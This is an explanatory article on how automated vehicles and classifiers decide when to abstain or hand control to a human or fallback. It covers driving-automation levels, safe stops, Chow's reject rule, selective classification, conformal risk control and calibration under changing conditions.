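# When AI systems should abstain or hand over control: thresholds, vehicle records and reporting incentives

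## What it means for a machine to abstain or hand over control

An automated system that may be wrong can abstain or hand over control instead of acting on its best guess. Abstaining means declining to give an answer or take an action when the system could have done so. Handing over means transferring control, on the system's own initiative, to a fallback such as a human driver, a worker in a distant office, a simpler controller, or a routine that brings a vehicle to a stop. Researchers have studied abstention since at least 1970, mostly for programs that sort things into categories. Designers of automated vehicles face a version of the problem in which the vehicle keeps moving while the software selects a response.

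A car driving itself along a highway at 108 km/h (about 67 mph) enters fog that partly obscures its cameras' view. The software can continue as before, slow down and keep driving, warn the person in the driver's seat and ask them to drive, or stop the car. Continuing and slowing down are ways of acting, since the software still steers. Asking the person to drive is a handover. Stopping is also a handover in a broad sense, and a safe stop is the fallback.

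In the simplest design, the system stops acting and yields when its estimate of risk or uncertainty reaches a set threshold. A car can keep driving if its software estimates a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to detect an obstacle, but not if the estimate is one in ten. The right threshold between those two depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on what the fallback can do.

The fallback also needs time to take over. Lead time is the interval between a takeover request and the moment the fallback must be in control. Suppose the cameras can detect a stationary truck at 100 meters in this fog. If the software requests a takeover only when it detects the truck, and the car does not brake, the driver has a little over three seconds. At half the speed, the driver has almost seven. Slowing down therefore lengthens the lead time of any later handover, even though it does not itself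 transfer control.

### Requests, takeovers and remote help

A system can abstain even when nobody is there to take over. A translation program, for example, abstains when it leaves a doubtful sentence blank. But a handover needs a recipient, and it can go badly because of the recipient even when the system was right to yield.

A takeover is a person's assumption of control, whether or not the system asked for it. The system's request is usually called a "request to intervene", which SAE International, the engineering association that maintains the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defined early on as a notification that the human driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The driver in the fog may take over without a request after seeing brake lights that the software has missed, or simply out of nervousness. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive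 Innovation, the car industry's US trade group, gives mechanical failure as a rare case in which the driver must take over and the system may issue no request. Because an unrequested takeover can have any of these causes, it is harder to interpret than a requested one. This also makes it harder to interpret disengagement reports, the tallies that California used to collect from companies testing automated cars.

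Help from a distance also comes in two forms. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules for automated vehicles, defines a remote assistant as someone outside the driver's seat who gives the vehicle information, advice or revised goals when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or who alerts it to the need to stop. A remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates in real time. If an assistant looks at a foggy camera feed and confirms that the gray shape ahead is a parked truck, the car is still driving itself, but if a remote driver steers around the truck, the car is no longer in control. The department's older rules used one term, "remote operator", and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that the two newer terms specify more accurately who does what. The difference matters in practice because a lost or slow data connection, which is only a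 nuisance to an assistant, is dangerous when someone is steering remotely.

### The two basic errors

A system that can yield may still fail to do so when it should, as when a car holds its speed and hits a truck. It may also yield when it should have acted, as when a car alarms its driver or stops even though the fog is thin and the road is empty. A late request for the driver to take over counts as a failure to yield, because a request made one second before the collision is little more useful than none.

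Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, because the estimate of risk is rough. If a car's cameras return much the same gray image from an empty road as from a road with a gray truck on it, any threshold low enough to make the car hand over control before it reaches the truck will also make it hand over control on many empty roads. If the designers raise the threshold to reduce those false alarms, the car will drive on toward some of the trucks as well. To reduce both errors at once, they need sensors or software that give a better estimate, such as a radar that can distinguish the two roads.

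The cause of a rough estimate also matters, because it affects the remedy. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, distinguishes two causes. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of cases, for instance because the input lacks the information needed to decide. The second is novelty, where the case differs too much from anything in the training data. Fog can produce either. If the images of the truck and the empty road really are alike, further training on foggy images will not separate them, and the car needs another sensor or has to yield. If the developers trained the software only in sunshine, footage of fog may well help.

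Yielding control needlessly can cause harm on a road. A sudden stop in fog puts an obstacle in front of the next car, and a handover gives control to someone who may have been reading. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulated highway traffic passing through road works, where some of the cars could drive themselves until the works forced a handover. As the share of these cars rose, conflicts (near misses or evasive maneuvers) involving a single vehicle became rarer, but conflicts between several vehicles became more likely. Late or poorly executed takeovers could easily set off new conflicts. The study illustrates how yielding can move risk from one car to its neighbors, but because it is a computer model with assumed reaction times and doesn't measure crashes, it gives little indication of how many to expect.

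### Levels 2, 3 and 4: who is the fallback, and how soon must it respond?

Most discussion of automated cars uses the numbered levels in SAE International's standard J3016. The levels are based on the "dynamic driving task," which California, following SAE, defines as everything a driver does in real time: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. Choosing the destination is not part of it. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A system built for clear weather is outside its domain in thick fog even if every component is working properly.

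At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and a person must supervise constantly. That person is the fallback at every moment and has no guaranteed lead time, because the car is not required to give a warning. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* makes the legal and practical point that anyone the design expects to pay attention is still driving, so in the fog, a Level 2 driver should have noticed the weather before the software did.

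The handover matters most at Level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task within its domain and the person may stop watching the road but must respond when asked. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, says the system makes this request when it approaches the edge of its domain. That works well when a map can show the edge, such as the end of a highway, but less well for weather. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a snowstorm as an example of when the system would alert the driver, but snow or fog can arrive with little notice.

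Xu and colleagues simulated the Level 3 sequence in steps. The system asks the driver to take over and reserves a fixed time for a response, for example 10 seconds. If the driver responds, performance is below normal at first and recovers over a short period as the driver regains a picture of the traffic. If the driver does not respond in time, the car brakes at a constant rate, for example 3 meters per second squared, until it stops. With those example values, the car in the fog would travel 300 meters during the reserved time and another 150 meters while braking. Because it can see only 100 meters ahead, it has to ask in response to the fog itself, before any particular obstacle appears.

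A Level 3 user must respond to vehicle failures as well as to requests to take over. SAE's table of roles, reproduced in the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, requires the user to be receptive to these failures and to act on them in a timely manner. The revised standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), keeps this in its short description of Level 3, where human driving is needed after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", though SAE warns that its short descriptions are not the definitions. A user who is watching a film may find it hard to notice even an "evident" malfunction.

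At Level 4, the system performs the fallback itself, so if the trip cannot continue, it must bring the car to a safe state without needing anyone in the vehicle to drive. California's definition of fallback allows a person who takes over from a Level 3 system, for example in fog, either to keep driving or to stop, but it allows an automated system only to stop.

The automation level belongs to the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 on the street afterwards. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to each party, whatever they actually do. Under ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a driver who neglects to watch the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. For the same reason, a test car built for Level 4 remains a Level 4 design with an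 employee behind the wheel. California requires the test driver to supervise and to be capable of taking over immediately, which in practice is close to the job of a Level 2 driver.

### What counts as a safe stop

A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition, which California defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car should stop, although stopping on a wide shoulder is very different from stopping in the middle lane of a highway.

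The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to close this gap by splitting the concept in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its present limits, including those of its automated driving system. The expected condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane satisfies both. Suppose instead that a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, but the car can still roll and the shoulder is free. A stop in the lane may be the best the system can manage, but it fails to meet the expected condition, which is a stop on the shoulder.

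Without a minimum standard of this kind, according to the proposal, the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, every system that reliably stops somewhere reaches it, and a car that can only halt in its own lane when the driver fails to respond would count as Level 4. The argument seems right, but someone has to decide which parts of a car belong to the driving system, a difficulty acknowledged in the proposal, and a brake actuator could be classified either way. Fog is also a hard case. Stopping in the lane may have to do if the weather would have kept anyone from finding the shoulder, but the system has fallen short if a person could have found it and the cameras could not.

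Regulators have been changing their terms in this area. California's motor vehicle department, in the reasons it gave for its proposed rules, introduced the term "vehicle immobilization" for a stop in an active travel lane from which the car cannot continue without retrieval or manual help. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a May 2026 draft amendment to United Nations rules that would in one place replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with a weaker phrase, "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

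### Tasks that can wait and tasks that cannot

Abstention is much easier outside driving. Hendrickx and colleagues name medical diagnosis as a field where wrong predictions can do serious harm and where a model could defer to a human expert. For example, a model that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased can return a special "reject" symbol instead of an answer, and the scan then goes to a doctor. If the model rejects 20 doubtful scans out of 200, the doctor doesn't have to read the other 180, and the model's accuracy on those 180 should be better than on all 200.

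This handover is low-risk in almost every respect. The scan will be the same an hour later, and the doctor starts with all the information the program had and can consult a colleague or order another scan. An unnecessary handover takes some of the doctor's time and causes some delay for the patient. The hospital can therefore set a cautious threshold and worry mainly about the workload.

A moving car has no equivalent of the reject symbol that a classifier can return instead of an answer. If the software stopped issuing steering commands at highway speed, the car would travel another 30 meters in the next second in whatever direction it was pointing. The driver who takes over also faces a different problem from the one that prompted the request, because a truck ahead may be closer and the traffic has moved. A person who drives better than the software in fog can still be a worse fallback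 if the request leaves too little time to use that skill.

How long a system can wait for a person depends on how fast the situation gets worse while nobody acts, which does not divide neatly between medicine and driving. A scan of a patient with a suspected stroke cannot sit in a queue overnight, but a driverless taxi parked at a curb can wait several minutes for advice about a blocked street. A vehicle can sometimes gain time by stopping somewhere safer. Once the car in the fog has reached a wide shoulder, a remote assistant has time to study the camera feed and a driver has time to look around before moving off. Stopping in the traffic lane gains much less time because vehicles are still approaching from behind.

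## How to choose the threshold: by cost or by permitted error rate

Designers can choose a threshold by assigning a loss to each outcome and having the system abstain whenever acting has the higher expected loss, or by fixing an acceptable error rate and letting the system abstain as often as it must to stay within it. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked out a version of each method for a machine that reads numerals in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, gave the machine the option of rejecting a character instead of guessing.

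### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and abstaining always costs c. If the system's best answer has probability r of being right, giving that answer costs 1 − r on average. This is no more than c when r ≥ 1 − c, so Chow's rule is to answer only if the probability of being right is at least 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the machine should read a character only if its best guess is at least 90% likely to be right. If a smudged character is 95% likely to be a 4, reading it as a 4 has an expected loss of 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 loss from rejecting it, so the machine should read it. If the probability is 80%, the expected loss is 0.2 and the machine should reject the character.

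Chow's 1970 paper (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, IEEE Press, 1977) gives the rule for other costs. The highest acceptable chance of error, t, is how much more a rejection costs than a right answer, divided by how much more a mistake costs than a right answer. If correcting a misread digit costs $50, having a clerk read a rejected digit costs $1 and a correct reading costs nothing, t is 1/50, so the machine should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. The error rate can never exceed t, because the machine accepts no character with a higher chance of error.

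Chow also showed that t is the rate at which additional rejections reduce errors. If the designer lowers the threshold slightly, the newly rejected cases each have a chance of error of about t. Avoiding one error therefore means giving up ten answers at t = 0.1, nine of which were right, and 100 answers at t = 0.01, 99 of which were right. As the threshold falls, more correct answers are lost for each error avoided.

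### Testing the rule's assumptions

The rule gives the best result only if the designer knows the costs, the probabilities are correct and abstaining has a fixed cost, but any of these conditions can fail to hold.

Costs are often hard to state. Chow's 1957 version allowed a different cost for each kind of mistake, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9, but someone still had to supply the numbers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives disengaging an autopilot as an example where meaningful costs are hard to set. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) points to cases where the two costs come in different units, as when a hospital must weigh a missed tumor against minutes of a doctor's time. A designer who cannot state the costs can instead limit how often the system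 rejects each class of case, as in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018).

The difficulty of estimating costs is a real objection, but it may matter less than it seems, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of an abstention. A designer who is unsure whether an error is 50 or 200 times as costly as an abstention has to choose between confidence thresholds of 98% and 99.5%. If few cases fall between those two figures, a rough estimate of the ratio is enough.

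Correct probabilities are a more demanding requirement, but the rule only needs estimates accurate enough to put each case on the right side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%, because both are above the 80% threshold. But if a system reports 95% confidence in cases that it gets right only 80% of the time, then with c = 0.1 it will answer them at an average cost of 0.2, when abstaining would cost 0.1.

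Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, so that a machine that is overconfident about 9s, for example, needs more confidence before it reports one. Chow had hoped that designers could calculate the error rate from the machine's own probabilities, without the expense of having people check its answers. But Fukunaga and Kessell, in a later paper in the same IEEE Press volume, found that such calculations underestimate the actual error when the designer estimates the model's parameters from samples.

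In theory, the easiest assumption to relax is that abstaining has a fixed cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost as c(x), where x is the individual case, so the threshold varies from case to case. The cost of rejecting a scan is low when the doctor has a free hour and higher when 50 other scans are waiting. In a moving car, the cost of abstaining can change within seconds, and most of it is the chance that the fallback will crash the car.

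### When the fallback can crash too

For a vehicle, let p be the chance of a crash if the system continues and q the chance of a crash if the fallback takes over. Let C be the cost of a crash and T the cost of the transfer itself, such as the driver's lost time and annoyance. Continuing costs p × C on average, and yielding costs T + q × C. The system should yield when

p × C > T + q × C.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the fallback never crashes. With q = 0, the system should yield when p is greater than T/C, which takes the place of Chow's c. When q is not zero, the system should yield only if the fallback is safer by enough to justify the transfer, which means p − q must be greater than T/C. A system with a 5% chance of crashing should keep control if the only available fallback has a 6% chance.

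The table gives an example with C = 1 and p = 0.001. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic because a person with less warning is more likely to crash.

| Notice given to the driver | q | T | Cost of continuing | Cost of yielding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | Yield |
| 1 second | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0201 | Continue |

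The system is equally likely to crash in both rows, and only the notice differs. With ten seconds' notice, it should hand over control if its own chance of crashing is above 0.0003. With one second, the threshold is 0.0201, which is 67 times higher, so no single threshold on the software's confidence can be right in both situations.

The car also has to decide whether to hand over control before it reaches the danger. Suppose the road is clear, but there is a bank of fog ten seconds ahead, with a 10% chance of being too thick for the car's cameras. If the car waits to find out, the driver will get one second's notice. Waiting has an average cost of 10% of 0.0201, or about 0.002, which is almost seven times the 0.0003 cost of asking the driver to take over now. Asking now is therefore better, even though the software can still see the road clearly and nine out of ten such requests will turn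 out to be needless. On these numbers, the car should ask as soon as the forecast chance of fog too thick for its cameras passes 1.5%.

A threshold on present confidence would trigger the handover too late, because the cameras work perfectly until the car enters the fog. By the time confidence drops, an easy handover is no longer possible. The p in the inequality therefore has to be a forecast that covers what could happen between now and the last moment at which the fallback could still take over safely.

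The value of q may also depend on the threshold. A driver who has answered many needless requests may be slower to answer the next one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on takeovers, reports that drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms. A designer who ignores this dependence will overestimate the benefit of lowering the threshold.

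### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Control engineers have long had a way to choose when to switch without estimating p. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine, a simpler and better-tested controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground and uses a predefined roll-and-pull maneuver as its backup. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

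Engineers set the switching point by working out the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. The monitor switches to the backup at the edge of that region. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, the machine could cross the edge between two checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

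In the earlier example, the car in fog can detect obstacles 100 meters ahead, and its backup brakes at 3 meters per second squared. From 88 km/h, it can stop in just under 100 meters. If half a second passes before the brakes act, the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance falls to about 83 km/h. Above that speed, a stationary truck could appear too late for the backup to stop the car in time, so the monitor should slow the car to that speed before it detects any truck, no matter how high the software's estimated probability that the road is empty.

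This method switches early enough to keep q in the inequality close to zero. However, it may switch often when nothing is wrong, particularly if the engineers have drawn the recovery region too small. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how well engineers can characterize the region limits the quality of the switching rule. Engineers can do this for brakes, but a human driver has no equations of motion, so designers use time as the margin instead. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes giving each driver the predicted takeover time plus a buffer, which works only if the prediction is good.

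### Fixing an error rate instead

In the other approach, the designer sets a maximum error rate and the system abstains as often as it must to stay within it, so no one has to specify costs. Researchers call this selective classification. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defined its two main quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If a program answers 800 cases out of 1,000 and gets 16 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%.

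To compare thresholds, a designer sorts the test cases by confidence and moves the threshold from strict to lax, recording at each step the share of cases the system answers and its error rate on those cases. Plotting these gives the risk-coverage curve. The confidence scores do not have to be correct probabilities, because only their order affects the curve. If every score were twice as high as it should be, the curve would be the same.

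Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Without abstaining, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. The table shows its results on new photographs under three error limits.

| Permitted error rate | Share of photographs answered | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

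In these figures, tightening the limit from 5% to 2% adds about 3.3 abstentions for every error avoided, and tightening it from 2% to 1% adds about 11. An organization that insists on the 1% limit is acting as if an error were at least 11 times as bad as an abstention, even if nobody there has discussed that ratio. Franc and colleagues proved more generally that the best strategy has the same form whether the designer fixes a cost, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. It accepts a case if the expected loss is below some cutoff and rejects it if the loss is above.

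A limit on the average error rate generally lets the system answer some cases whose own risk of error is higher than the limit. In the photograph example, the cases that the system answered under the 2% limit but not under the 1% limit had an error rate of almost 9%. The many easy photographs kept the average low.

Some error limits can be met only by abstaining often. Suppose a system is wrong in a share μ of all cases, and the permitted error rate among the cases it answers is α. Even if it could identify its errors perfectly and abstained only on those, it would have to abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this formula to language models that pick out names in text. With a 10% limit, a model that was wrong 24% of the time had to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and a smaller model that was wrong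 42% of the time had to abstain on at least 35.6%. Real systems cannot identify their errors perfectly, so they have to abstain more than this. The formula is a useful first check because it needs only a measured error rate.

Guaranteeing an error rate of zero can require a system to reject every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed this for some common types of classifier when the mix of cases is unfavorable.

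### How much a test set can prove

A system's error rate in later use may differ from the rate measured on test cases. Suppose it answers 1,000 held-out cases (cases kept out of its training) and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample happened to be easy. The standard way to allow for this is to find the highest true rate at which a result this good would still be plausible. If the true rate were 1.7%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 10 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.7%.

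Geifman and El-Yaniv used this exact binomial calculation, which they say gives the tightest possible bound in this setting. Even with no errors in 1,000 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%.

The calculation assumes that the designer fixed the threshold before looking at the data. In practice, designers usually try several thresholds and keep the one that does best, and some will look good by luck. If each of ten thresholds had an independent 5% chance of passing when it should fail, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40%. Results from the same data are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

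Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound among the thresholds tried. Their algorithm repeatedly halves the search range, so a sample of about 1,000 cases takes ten steps, and each step is allowed 0.5%. The upper bound for 10 errors in 1,000 then rises from 1.7% to about 2.1%. *Learn then Test* (2021) generalizes the idea by treating each threshold as a hypothesis, and counts errors only among the cases that pass it.

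Kotte uses a less conservative correction, in which the designer starts with the strictest threshold, tests progressively laxer ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it first passes the strictest bad one, which happens at most 5% of the time, so the 5% doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds. The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its error rate on another, but that requires more data.

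### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that return a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guaranteed minimum chance that the set contains the true answer, even if the model is poor. Suppose a system reads speed-limit signs, and its designer has 99 held-out photographs with known answers. The designer uses the model to score how poorly the true answer fits each photograph, ranks the scores from best fit to worst, and takes the 90th as a cutoff. For a new photograph, the system lists every speed limit that fits at least that well. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so the list will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

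A designer can turn this into an abstention rule by letting the car act when the list contains a single speed limit and hand over control when it contains several. But the 90% applies to all photographs together. If the system acts on only half of them, all the errors could fall in that half, and up to 20% of its actions could be wrong. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between methods that limit errors among all cases and those that limit errors among accepted ones. Users usually have the limit on accepted cases in mind.

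Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss and can set the abstention threshold directly. The guarantee depends on the version. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the method to language models solving problems and limits the average error rate across all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn. If 100 companies each calibrated a system to a 1% limit, their average true error rate would be at most 1%, but some could be at 2%. Kotte's version limits the probability that a given threshold produces an error rate above the limit. With that probability set at 5%, on average at most 5 of the 100 companies would exceed the limit. Someone buying a single system should prefer the second guarantee, though it requires more data or more abstention.

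### An average can hide a bad subgroup

None of these guarantees applies to each type of case separately. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 accepted cases are in clear weather, with 1 error, and 100 are in fog, with 9 errors. The overall error rate is 1%, but the rate in fog is 9%, so someone who drives mainly in fog gets almost no benefit from the overall guarantee.

The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of case, as Fumera and colleagues proposed for each class. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested this on language models that fill in the fields of commands to other software, where an error in a sensitive field, such as a credential, matters more than an error elsewhere. Under new conditions, a single threshold met the risk targets 42.5 percentage points less often than separate thresholds for each type of field. The test covered only one kind of software, so the size of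 the gap may be different for vehicles.

Setting a separate threshold for each condition also takes more data. With 9 errors in 100 foggy cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate in fog is about 15%. A designer who splits the data further, such as into fog at night on wet roads, will soon have too few cases for a useful bound. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which subgroups matter most, and they may overlook an important one.

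### What happens when conditions change

All of these guarantees require future cases to resemble the test cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that if they don't, the risk rises by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. Suppose the share of fog in the example rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes. The distance is 10 percentage points, so a limit of 1% becomes 11%. The actual error rate would rise only to about 1.9%, but a designer would need to know the error rate in fog separately to calculate that.

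Recent work suggests that confidence scores themselves become less useful under such changes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured how far real systems fall short of ranking cases perfectly from easy to hard. The shortfall grew as conditions changed more, and abstaining no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones. The tests included a cancer-detection dataset with images from a different hospital system. Temperature scaling, a common correction that rescales confidence scores, improved calibration but did not reduce the shortfall, because the problem was the order of the cases.

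Missing information can cause the same problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a Gemini model's confidence shifted only modestly when it was given a third as many frames of each video. Such a model would keep answering nearly as often with much less information. Fog similarly reduces what a camera can see, so a car should probably monitor visibility directly, in addition to the software's confidence.

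Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in cases where the model's basic error rate was above the permitted error limit. The systems exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each observed result, did no better on these abrupt changes at any of the seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. However, it cut violations from 60% to 4% in a test of gradual drift.

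Kotte traces the failure to feedback that covers only the answers a system gives. A monitor that received feedback on every case, including the rejected ones, certified none of the 16 transfers, while passing 65% to 97% of answers where the limit was achievable. Cars are closer to the situation with partial feedback, because once the driver has taken over, nobody directly observes whether the software would have handled the situation safely. The record is therefore fullest for the cases in which the car kept control.

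Abstaining is one of the few ways to keep a guarantee when designers know nothing about how conditions will change. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews the theory and concludes that, if conditions can change arbitrarily, designers must either make assumptions about the change or accept that the system will not act in every case. However, a system can meet almost any error limit by rejecting nearly everything, which can make it useless.

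Liu and colleagues studied the case where an operator also requires a minimum coverage. Their procedure either certifies that a threshold meets both requirements in the new conditions or certifies nothing. In simulations of 1,024 settings, it certified 583 when given the exact change in the mix of cases, but only 8 when it had to estimate that change. None of its certificates violated the guarantee. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact showed statistically significant violations in 662 settings. The amount of data needed roughly quadruples each time the margin from the limit of what is possible halves.

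The researchers then tried a real change, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, and the procedure returned no threshold. A later diagnosis suggested that the required coverage was not achievable at the permitted error rate. Such a result shows the operator that no threshold will help and that the remedy has to be a better model, a looser error limit or less automation.

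### When each approach works better

Choosing the threshold by cost works better when the quality of the fallback varies, because an error limit ignores the fallback. A program with a 1% limit on each case would hand over a scan that it has a 2% chance of misreading, even if the only doctor on duty has a 5% chance of misreading it. A car with a fixed error limit would hand over control with one second left, which was the worse choice by a factor of 20 in the worked example.

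An error limit is also hard to apply to rare, severe errors. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs in fewer than one in a million cases, a designer needs about three million cases without an error, all from the same conditions. The p and q in the inequality are no easier to observe, so designers have to estimate them from simulations, near misses and crash records. But a comparison can still identify the better option when the estimates are poor. In the worked example with ten seconds' notice, yielding remains better until q is 4.5 times as high as assumed. With one second's notice, continuing remains better unless q is less than a twentieth of the assumed value.

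An error limit is the better choice when there are many similar cases, people can check the answers, and a rejected case can wait, as in reading scans or processing forms. An error limit also suits organizations that can agree on a tolerable error rate but not on the cost of an error. They should still report coverage next to the error rate, set separate limits for the subgroups that matter most, and recalibrate when the mix of cases changes.

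A vehicle can use both methods. Its object detector processes huge numbers of images that people can label afterward, so it is practical to set an error limit for each type of weather. The decision to hand over control should be based on the comparison of costs. The detector's measured error rate in the weather ahead is one input to p, and the time remaining is the main input to q.

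## Whether a system can tell that it is likely to be wrong

Any threshold needs a signal, a number that rises as the system becomes more likely to be wrong. The signal can come from the model's own output, from other models, or from instruments that examine only the input. Each source misses some kinds of error, and even a carefully chosen threshold cannot help when the signal does not rise.

### Calibration

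A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. A tester can check a system's calibration by grouping its answers by stated confidence and counting the right ones in each group. The table does this for 1,000 answers, with invented figures.

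| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 243 | 81% |
| 99% | 500 | 450 | 90% |

This system is well calibrated at 60% and 80% but overconfident at 99%. A designer who lets it answer only when its confidence is above 98% would expect 5 errors among the 500 answers and get 50. The problem looks smaller in the overall averages, where mean stated confidence is 85.5% and mean accuracy is 81.1%. Dangerous tasks use thresholds at the top of the scale, so testers should check calibration most carefully there.

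A system that abstains needs a signal that separates risky cases from safe ones, as well as good calibration. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. Rescaling the percentages cannot add the missing separation between cases.

### Why a model can be confident about something it has never seen

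The two causes of error that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish, ambiguity and novelty, affect a model's output differently. When the input is ambiguous, such as a gray shape that could equally be a truck or a bank of fog, a good model divides its probability between the possibilities. If the input is unfamiliar, however, the output can be almost anything, including near certainty.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier has learned to tell cars from trucks by their length. It computes a score s, equal to the length in meters minus 7, and converts the score to a probability of "truck" with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A car 4.5 meters long gets a truck probability of about 8%, and a truck 12 meters long gets 99.3%. A 100-meter train crossing the road ahead gets a score of 93 and a truck probability that differs from 100% by less than one part in 10^40.

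Training never corrected the score at 100 meters because no training example was that long. The score kept growing with distance from the boundary between the two classes. The probabilities of "car" and "truck" also have to add up to 100%, so the model can't assign any probability to "neither". Large neural networks are far more complicated, but many have the same two properties. Common designs behave linearly in each region of possible inputs, so their scores usually keep growing in a straight line far from the training data.

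According to Hendrickx and colleagues, novelty can come from situations missing from the training set, inputs designed to mislead the model, outliers such as readings from a broken sensor, and gradual change in the world. Their category of ambiguity also includes models too simple for the pattern they must learn, such as a straight line dividing two classes whose true border is curved. More data will not help such a model, and it can be confident when it puts a case in the wrong class.

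### Output probability

The probability that a model assigns to its own answer is the easiest signal to obtain, since the model computes it anyway. It is often good at identifying ambiguous cases. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a rejection rule based on the model's output is only as good as the confidence measure it uses, and the train example shows how badly that measure can fail on unfamiliar input.

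Later training can also distort the probabilities. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), fine-tuning often sharpens a language model's probabilities, making it appear more certain, and training on human ratings can reward confident responses whether or not they are correct. Language models also assign probabilities to particular strings of words, so a model that is sure of a fact may still give each possible wording a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it.

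### Disagreement among several models

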